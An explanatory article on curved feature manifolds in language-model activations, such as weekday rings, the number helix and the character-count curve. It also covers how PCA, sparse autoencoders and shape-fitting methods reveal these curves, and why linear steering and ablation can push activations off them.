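# Curved feature manifolds in language models and the limits of linear projection for control

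## Activations, flat subspaces and curved manifolds

Language models convert each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations, and the activations for some concepts form regular shapes. In several models, for instance, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a ring in calendar order. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. These shapes matter for controlling models because the standard tools for changing a model's behaviour from the inside are linear. They push an activation along a straight line, or flatten it onto a line or a plane. A straight push can move an activation off the curve to a place where the model's own activations never fall. Researchers don't yet know how much of the degraded output that follows strong interventions is caused by this.

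### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of d numbers for each token, where d is usually in the thousands. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and it is a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. Lengths, angles and straight lines work in this space as they do in two dimensions.

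Most of the research concerns one particular vector, the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output from that vector and adds the output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

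h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The residual stream at any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. This makes intervention easy because a researcher can add a vector at one layer, and later layers take the new sum as their input. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the 412th coordinate to stand for anything, and a concept may lie along any direction.

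### Directions, subspaces and how to find them

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The product vᵀh (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) measures how far the activation h extends along v. One direction through a chosen centre gives a line, two give a plane, and k give a flat set of k dimensions. Here, "subspace" means any of these flat sets, whether or not it passes through the origin.

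To compute with a k-dimensional subspace, one uses a d × k matrix U whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that subspace. Uᵀh is a list of k coordinates, and UUᵀh is the corresponding vector of d numbers in the full space.

There are two common ways to get the directions. The simpler one needs prompts labeled by whether they express a concept. A researcher averages the activations for each of the two groups and subtracts one average from the other to get the difference-in-means vector.

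The other way is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. PCA subtracts the mean from a set of points, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first k directions form U, and PCA also gives the share of the variance along each one. The result depends heavily on which points are used. Researchers often run PCA on centroids, one average activation per value of a concept, because averaging over many prompts removes most of what differs between them.

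Subtracting two means and running PCA can give different answers on the same data, and the two methods rest on different assumptions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that subtracting means requires no notion of length or angle, whereas PCA compares variances in different directions and so depends on the scale of each coordinate.

### Three linear operations

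Linear steering adds a vector:

h → h + av

Here v is the steering vector, which is often a difference in means and need not have length 1, and a is a number that sets the steering strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives this formula as the basic form of activation steering. The formula moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, wherever the activation started.

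Removal, or ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies in a subspace:

h → h − UUᵀ(h − m)

The vector m is the centre, normally the mean activation over some reference set of text. The formula subtracts from h the part of its offset from m that lies inside the subspace. Afterwards, all activations have the same k coordinates inside the subspace, each set to its average value.

The opposite operation keeps only the subspace:

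h → m + UUᵀ(h − m)

Keeping only the subspace preserves its k coordinates and sets all the others to their average values. This uses the same matrix as removing the subspace but is much more drastic. With d = 4,096 and a plane (k = 2), removal fixes 2 coordinates, while keeping only the plane fixes the other 4,094.

Some work omits the mean m, which can cause damage unrelated to curvature. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of removing language information from activations, writes removal as h − λUUᵀh, where λ sets the dose. At full dose this differs from the formula above by the constant −UUᵀm, so every activation undergoes the same extra shift, whatever the input. The shift is large if the mean lies far from the origin along the removed directions. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves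 that the average squared size of an edit is the sum of two parts. One depends on the projection, and the other depends on how far the edit moves the mean and is zero only when the edit leaves the mean unchanged.

Adding a vector to activations also uses it differently from projecting it out. Yao and colleagues take the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had estimated one difference-in-means vector for refusal, added it to activations to produce refusals, and projected it out to suppress them. The vector's length matters when it is added, but projecting it out depends only on the line through it. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about how the model represents refusal.

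Subtracting the projection twice instead of once reflects the activation to the other side of the flat set, which *MidSteer* (2026) describes as a way to switch a concept for its opposite. *LEACE* projects at a slant that depends on how the activations vary, so its average edit is smaller than that of a perpendicular projection that erases the same concept. A perpendicular projection always sends h to the nearest point of the flat set. But the formula doesn't account for where the model's activations lie within that set, which matters if they lie on a curved manifold.

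### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for these tools rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. A feature is a model's internal representation of a concept. The hypothesis's current popularity goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which cited older findings about word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen".

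In its one-direction form the hypothesis makes two claims, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set apart: every feature lies along a single line, and an activation is a sum of a small number of such features. In symbols,

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction and each cᵢ is a number, the strength of that feature for the input at hand. A strong version says this of all concepts, a weak version only of some. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore want each claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. They also want researchers to say whether they mean that a feature can be read off linearly or that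 the model's later computation uses it. A successful linear probe (a linear formula fitted to predict a concept from activations) supports only the former.

The several-direction form keeps the sum and drops the lines:

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of kᵢ numbers, and the d × kᵢ matrix Vᵢ maps that list into its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Engels and colleagues require each fᵢ to be irreducible, so that it is not just a group of one-direction features. This means that no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. Points on a circle are irreducible because the value of one coordinate limits the possible values of the other.

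Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition of linear features conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale. He considered the second much deeper. Under his definition, which he offered tentatively, a feature with several dimensions can still be linear.

### Manifolds, curvature and two kinds of dimension

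A manifold is a set of points that looks flat up close. A small enough piece of a curve resembles a straight line, and a small enough piece of a surface resembles a plane. Curvature measures how quickly the set bends away from that flat approximation as one moves along it. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so circles bend less sharply as they get larger.

This curvature is defined relative to the surrounding space. An ant that could measure only distances along a wire ring could not tell from any short stretch that the wire was bent. Steering vectors and projections operate in the surrounding space, so curvature relative to that space matters for them.

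Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. Two opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circle. For neighbouring points, the two distances are nearly equal. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a straight line between nearby points deviates from the geodesic by an amount that shrinks with the square of their distance, if the curvature is bounded. Small linear moves on a curved manifold are therefore fairly safe, but long ones may not be.

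Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, which is one for any curve and two for any surface. Linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole manifold. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) measures both on the same activations. It estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances from each point to its successive nearest neighbours, and linear dimension by counting the PCA directions needed to explain 99% of the variance.

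In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text, which it needs to break lines at a fixed width. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six directions held 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve. The curve is one-dimensional, but the flat subspace needed to hold it has about six dimensions.

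| Set of points | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Curved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 1 | 1 | No |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Filled disc | 2 | 2 | No |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | About 6 | Yes |

The linear dimension always depends on a cutoff. Ninety-five per cent is a convention, and Olah warned against treating the remainder as noise, since the minor directions may give the manifold its correct distances.

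### Curved, yet inside a flat subspace

A curved feature can lie in a small flat subspace, as a circle lies in a plane. Evidence that a feature is curved is therefore not evidence that no small subspace contains it. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace is not a line.

A linear probe can also predict a feature well when the feature's values lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found this with the character count, which a linear probe predicted with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Similarly, someone who measured only a climber's height on a spiral staircase could tell how far up the climber was without learning that the stairs turn. The number of directions PCA finds can't distinguish a circle from a filled disc either, because both need two.

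Points can also lie in a subspace trivially, because any n points fit in a flat set of at most n − 1 dimensions. Seven weekday centroids fit in six dimensions however they are arranged, and the eleven language averages that Punglia and colleagues use fit in ten. The finding about character counts is informative because the 150 averages could have spanned 149 dimensions but nearly fit in six.

The subspace containing a curve is much larger than the curve itself. This matters for control because an edit can stay within the right subspace and still leave the activation off the manifold. For example, the plane containing a circle also includes the circle's center and points far outside it, where activations from ordinary inputs may never fall.

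*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that effective control has to respect the geometry of the representations. It also notes that extending this to broader natural language is an open problem, partly because continuous quantities are harder to identify there. Days and character counts have an order, so a researcher can sort the centroids and look for a curve, but the context of a whole input, meaning its domain, language, task or persona, mostly has no such order. Linear control can also fail without any curvature, because the steering vector is too long, the removal leaves out the mean, or the chosen subspace carries other features. It therefore remains to be settled whether context is curved or lies in flat subspaces with no bend that matters, and whether curvature is the reason when linear control degrades a model's output.

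## Circles, helices and other curves found in model activations

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by searching for features that need more than one dimension, without specifying any concept in advance. Some of the candidates were rings of days, months and years. Most later studies instead pick a concept with a known order, such as numbers or dates, and fit a curve to its activations. The fitted curve can reflect the method more than the model, though a search can also miss curves that exist.

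### The search for irreducible features

The search needs a test for irreducibility, the requirement that no rotation or shift splits a feature into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Engels and colleagues call the two parts a and b and write p(a, b) for their probability distribution over all inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is separable if, for some rotation,

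p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

so that knowing a gives no information about b. It is a mixture if the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap and b is always zero in one of them. A feature with fewer dimensions would then be enough for that group.

Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so the test uses two scores. For the separability index, the researchers try 1,000 rotation angles, estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and keep the lowest value. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, so a value near zero means the feature splits into independent parts. For the mixture index, they look for the straight, narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. In two synthetic examples, the best band contained 64% of the points of a feature that looked like a mixture and 18% of the points of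 an irreducible one.

The candidates for this test came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, called the dictionary:

h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Each Dᵢ is a fixed vector of d numbers. Each zᵢ is a non-negative strength that is zero for most activations. Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty that grows with the number of non-zero strengths. Researchers usually interpret each dictionary vector as one feature, which fits the one-direction form of the linear representation hypothesis.

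A circle fits this scheme badly because, although a few dictionary vectors could span its plane, most points on the circle would then need several of them at once, which the penalty discourages. Training is more likely to produce many vectors that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring vectors would then be similar, so Engels and colleagues linked all pairs of dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) exceeded a threshold. They treated each connected group as a possible multi-dimensional feature, rebuilt the activations from that group's vectors alone, and ran PCA on the result.

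The researchers applied the method to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and to Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They used existing autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a ring in order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The rings usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions. The first direction tracked intensity, and the ring's radius changed with it, so the set is closer to a cone than to a single circle.

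The three GPT-2 rings ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups when the researchers combined the two scores. The researchers had already picked out these groups by eye before the ranking confirmed their choice. Combining the scores another way moves one ring down to 105th.

The order of the points around the ring is better evidence than its roundness that the structure is not an accident. Ignoring the starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million, so calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance. This doesn't show that the model uses the ring. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, while random guesses among the days or months would get about 7 and 12 right. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the numbers up to 100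 arranged in a U shape in GPT-2, but that arrangement played no causal role. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better on the calendar questions, but interventions are needed to establish whether their circles are the reason.

### Whether sparse autoencoders keep a curve in one piece

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they could not tell whether few exist or their clustering had missed them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that the clustering missed some.

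They distinguish three ways an autoencoder's dictionary can represent a curve of linear dimension k. The autoencoder captures the curve if one fixed group of at most k dictionary vectors reconstructs every point on it. It shatters the curve if different vectors cover different stretches with almost no overlap. It dilutes the curve if many redundant vectors cover overlapping stretches and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

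A synthetic test used 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point combined a few of the shapes. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four dictionary vectors per point. The shapes shattered when it used fewer and became diluted when it used more.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. They tested these autoencoders on concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years, for which PCA showed curves in the same layer. On average, none of the five types captured the curves compactly. Adding more dictionary vectors kept improving the reconstruction well past the linear dimension of each curve, which is the sign of dilution. Individual vectors acted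 as local detectors. On the curve for years, some responded to a particular last digit and so activated every ten years, while others responded to a decade.

The autoencoders had therefore preserved the geometry, but in pieces that someone must put back together. Similarity between dictionary vectors turned out to be a poor guide for this. Vectors that cover distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions, and vectors that span its subspace may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with the pattern of which vectors are active together. They recorded each vector as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

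p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ )

The terms bᵢ account for how often each vector is on, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining link between two vectors. Two vectors probably belong to the same curve if Jᵢⱼ is strongly positive, meaning that they tend to be on together (as in capture), or strongly negative, meaning that they exclude each other (as the pieces of a shattered curve do).

This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had specified, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison with cosine similarity is small, covering three concepts with three dictionary vectors each. It suggests that a search based on similarity will miss curves, but it doesn't cast doubt on the rings that such a search has found.

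Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models. Their direct evidence comes from concepts they chose because the values vary continuously, so we can't infer from it what share of all concepts have curved representations. They also acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

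### The number helix

Representations of numbers have a pattern that repeats every ten, as the dictionary vectors for years do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied this pattern in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and took the residual stream after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, gave strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The projection onto the first PCA direction jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. For the numbers from 0 to 99 alone, the projection rose roughly in a straight line. The researchers also used only numbers from 0 to 99 in their addition problems, so that every answer would be a single token in all three models.

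A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. The proposed shape has one line and four circles:

helix(a) = v₀a + Σ [ v_T cos(2πa/T) + w_T sin(2πa/T) ], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here a is the number, and the v's and w's are nine vectors that the researchers fit by linear regression after using PCA to reduce the activations to 100 dimensions. For whole numbers, the circle of period 2 is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(πa) is always zero. The circle of period 10 has ten points, one for each final digit.

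The period of 100 has weaker support than the others. It completes only one turn between 0 and 99, so the data contain no repetition that would confirm it. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of slow waves but included this one, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test whether the fit keeps the information the model needs, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for the original number, and measured how much the score (the logit) of the original answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, along with the rises for the real activation, a PCA reconstruction and a polynomial (a smooth curve that doesn't repeat).

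| Task | Real activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Whether a is even or odd | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does better than PCA on addition and subtraction but worse on three of the other tasks. On division it does no better than the polynomial. The helix therefore seems to describe the part of a number's activation that these models use for addition well, but to describe the number incompletely. Overfitting is unlikely, because holding out some numbers during fitting made no meaningful difference and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect.

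In one account of how GPT-J uses the helix for addition, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, like moving the hand of a clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b described the last token's activation better than PCA did with 27 dimensions.

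### The character-count curve

The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such formula. Gurnee and colleagues took their averages after layer 2, on ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In a dictionary of 10 million vectors from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten that responded to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the count grew. For most counts two of the ten were active, and combining them reproduced the curve with slight kinks.

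Averaging makes the curve look sharper than it is for any one token. Classifiers trained to recover the count from single activations had a typical error of about 5 characters. A single activation for count 42 therefore lies in a cloud that overlaps the clouds for neighbouring counts, and the thin line in the plots runs through the centres of these clouds. An edit can move an activation off the line without moving it outside the cloud, so judging whether an activation is off-distribution requires knowing the width of the cloud as well as the position of the line.

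Interventions give better evidence than a plot that the model uses this representation. Removing the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Within the six-dimensional subspace, replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads whose weights rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width. This lets the heads detect that the end of the line is near. The operation depends on how the counts are arranged, not only on which subspace they occupy.

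Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on its activations. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported a disagreement with Anthropic's account, so the details of the curve may be specific to one model.

### How PCA produces smooth curves

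The shape of the plotted curve also depends on PCA. Projecting a straight line onto a plane gives another line or a single point, so if the averages curve in a PCA plot, they don't lie on a line in the full space. But PCA can make a path with no particular shape look like a regular curve.

In a random walk through a space with thousands of dimensions, where every step goes in a new random direction, points are farther apart the more steps separate them, but the path has no other structure. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the first PCA coordinate is close to cos(πt) and the second is close to cos(2πt), apart from their scale. Since cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which a researcher would see as a smooth U. Adding the third coordinate, close to cos(3πt), gives a twisting curve.

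A random walk's variance is also concentrated, with about 76% in the first two directions. For a walk of 150 points, six directions hold about 91% of the variance, and twelve hold 95%. The character counts need only six to reach 95%, so they are more compact than a random walk. But twelve is a fairer comparison than the 149 dimensions that 150 averages could in principle fill.

PCA can also produce a ring from a cyclic concept such as the days of the week. If the similarity between two days depends only on how many days apart they are and falls steadily with that distance, the leading PCA directions are a sine and a cosine, and the seven average activations form a perfect ring when projected onto them. This can happen even if the seven points spread through all six dimensions available to them. The ring correctly shows that neighbouring days are more alike, but it can hide most of the rest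 of the arrangement.

Gurnee and colleagues use a toy model to show how projection into fewer dimensions produces ripples. They place 150 vectors around a circle in 150 dimensions, so that each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. When they project the vectors onto the top five directions, similarity falls with distance, becomes negative, and then rises again. They attribute the ripples in Claude to the model packing many counts into few dimensions. A PCA plot alone could not establish this, because the researcher's own projection could also cause the ripples. But the same pattern appears among the classifiers' vectors and the dictionary vectors, which they didn't obtain by PCA.

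### Time and place with the Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids choosing the shape from a PCA plot. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year in which a song came out. His Manifold Probe also fits the target. It looks for whichever function of the year a linear formula can best predict from the activation h. In symbols, it chooses a function f, a vector w and a number b to minimise the average of

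( f(year) − wᵀh − b )²

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win, and a penalty keeps it smooth. The probe then finds the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A last regression finds the direction uₖ in activation space that goes with each function, which gives the manifold:

φ(year) = u₁f₁(year) + u₂f₂(year) + …

These functions determine the curve's shape. If the years lay on a straight line, only one function would be predictable. If they lay on a circle, two functions would be predictable, a sine and a cosine.

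Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and of 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted it on half of each set and tested it on the other half. At layer 16, the most predictable function of time was almost the year itself, consistent with earlier findings that release dates are linearly readable. Other functions of time were also predictable, so the years lie on a curve whose main component is that roughly straight trend. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, the top five separated the decades. The top 32 functions for place picked out many individual states.

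The separation is only approximate. On held-out works, the R² values of the five rotated time functions ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, so more than half of their variation was unexplained. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. This is unlikely for songs and films, because styles and artists belong to particular periods, so part of the curve for time could reflect style.

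Modell also tested whether the curve affects the model's answers. For 1,400 works, he added 100 times the vector φ(year) for a chosen year to the activation at the end of the title. This made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. Points on the fitted curve are therefore useful steering vectors, but he did not compare them with points off the curve.

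### Scoring rival shapes against each other

None of these fits establishes that another shape would have done worse. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduce a method for comparing several shapes on the same activations. The researcher describes each candidate shape by the distances it implies between labels. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and let δ be the difference between two dates. The distances are then

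line: d = δ

circle: d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

The first and last days of the year are as far apart as possible on the line but coincide on the circle. Other candidates include a semicircle, a line with logarithmic spacing, and clusters in which every two different labels are the same distance apart.

For each candidate, the method fits a matrix W that maps activations into three dimensions so that the distances between the mapped points match the candidate's distances as closely as possible. It then measures the mismatch on activations that played no part in the fitting:

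S = Σ ( ‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs, and S is called the stress. A stress of zero would mean a perfect match, and the candidate with the lowest stress fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues used prompts that describe three people and when each did something, followed by the start of a sentence that the model must complete with a name. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. When the question was who did something first, calendar dates mostly fitted a circle best. When the same dates came before a question about the season, clusters fitted best at the end of the prompt. The shape thus depends on the task and the token examined, so a curve measured on one kind of prompt may not describe the activations on another. Lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but the labels in the dataset had that spacing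 too, so the researchers leave open whether it comes from the models or the data.

The differences between shapes are often small. For cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best shape 2.12, on a scale (−log S) where higher is better. The researchers resampled their data many times to choose the best shape for each of the time tasks, but a difference can be statistically reliable and still be small. They suggest a model may hold several representations of the same concept at once. The fit itself is real, though, since shuffling the labels for lengths of time in the same model lowered the score for a line from 2.17 to 0.47.

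The method can only choose among the shapes it is given, so the one it chooses may still be a poor description. W can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which can make a long, thin ellipse in activation space look like a circle. The chosen shape describes the rescaled activations, whereas steering and projection act on the original ones.

To test whether the models use the shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the date's activation in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise inside the fitted subspace reduced accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, so the model depends on information in the fitted subspace. But the noise moved activations both along the curve, to the wrong date, and off it, and the results don't show which movement reduced accuracy.

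## Why training produces curves, and whether they contradict linear representation

Language models learn to predict text, a task that does not explicitly require rings or helices. They may form curves because later layers can compute more from a bent line than from a straight one. They may also inherit a ring that is already present in how often words occur together. Both explanations may be true, but they have different consequences for the linear representation hypothesis, because an inherited ring might consist of ordinary one-direction features.

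### What a model gains by bending a line

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance is measured the shorter way round the calendar. They assume that each value z has its own vector φ(z) of length 1, which changes continuously with z. The vectors then have the same overall layout as the concept, so values on a line give a curve with two ends, and values on a cycle give a closed loop.

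This leaves open how much the curve bends. Bending helps because attention and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of an activation's coordinates, so later layers can immediately use anything that such a sum can compute. Take three temperatures: cold (z = −1), mild (z = 0) and hot (z = 1). If they lie on a straight line, φ(z) = zv₁, every weighted sum has the form αz + β and puts mild exactly halfway between cold and hot. No choice of α and β gives a high value for mild and a low value for both extremes. Now add a second, perpendicular direction:

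φ(z) = zv₁ + z²v₂

The coordinates become (−1, 1) for cold, (0, 0) for mild and (1, 1) for hot. One minus the second coordinate is 1 for mild and 0 for the other two, and the first coordinate still gives the temperature.

This simplifies an example from Modell and colleagues, who also keep every vector at length 1. In their version, a curve needs p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial in z up to degree p linearly readable.

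On a flat ring of months, any weighted sum of the coordinates rises once and falls once over the year. It can pick out the summer months but not the months with 31 days, which are scattered around the calendar. Picking those out would require the ring to bend out of the plane as well. If each month had its own perpendicular direction, a weighted sum could give any function of the month, but this would use twelve dimensions and place January no closer to February than to July. A ring with some bends out of the plane is a compromise between these two arrangements. The rings in Mistral 7B have such bends, but a plot of only two PCA directions hides them.

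This argument gives a reason curves would be useful. Modell and colleagues offer it as a working hypothesis and don't show that training produces curves for this reason.

### Distances along the curve

Their main theorem concerns distance. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, and falls as d grows. They write it as g(d²), where g(0) = 1 because every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so for small d

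‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Here g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps shows that geodesic distance on the manifold is proportional to distance in the concept, however the curve bends. Straight-line distance between far-apart points need not be proportional to distance in the concept.

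Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the geodesic distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. When they measured the gaps between years on a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation with geodesic distance rose to 0.99.

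The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because on any smooth curve without branches, some rescaling of the concept makes the two distances proportional, and the researchers chose this scale after the obvious one had failed. A test with a scale fixed in advance is stronger evidence. In one such test, on calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. But Modell and colleagues first had to project the vectors onto a few PCA directions, and they doubt that what they discarded was mostly noise, since it often had clear structure too.

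### Waves in the statistics of text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the ring from the text itself. They work with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. These give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The important quantity is approximately

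Mᵢⱼ = log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) )

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would suggest. Earlier work had found that these models learn vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix M as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

Karkada and colleagues assume that, for a concept such as the month, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the gap between the two values. January and April are then linked as strongly as April and July. They find that this describes real text well. With four months and invented numbers, M could be:

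| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| April | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| October | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (4, 0, −4, 0), which is the same pattern four times as large. A pattern that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix has four perpendicular ones:

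| Pattern over the four months | Eigenvalue | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | Constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 4 | Cosine, one cycle a year |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 4 | Sine, one cycle a year |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | Wave, two cycles a year |

To get the months' coordinates, one scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant pattern gives every month the same coordinate, so PCA removes it along with the mean. The other three give

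January: (1.41, 0, 0.71)

April: (0, 1.41, −0.71)

July: (−1.41, 0, 0.71)

October: (0, −1.41, −0.71)

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle of radius 1.41 in calendar order. The third goes up, down, up and down around the circle, a ripple like the one in the character-count curve.

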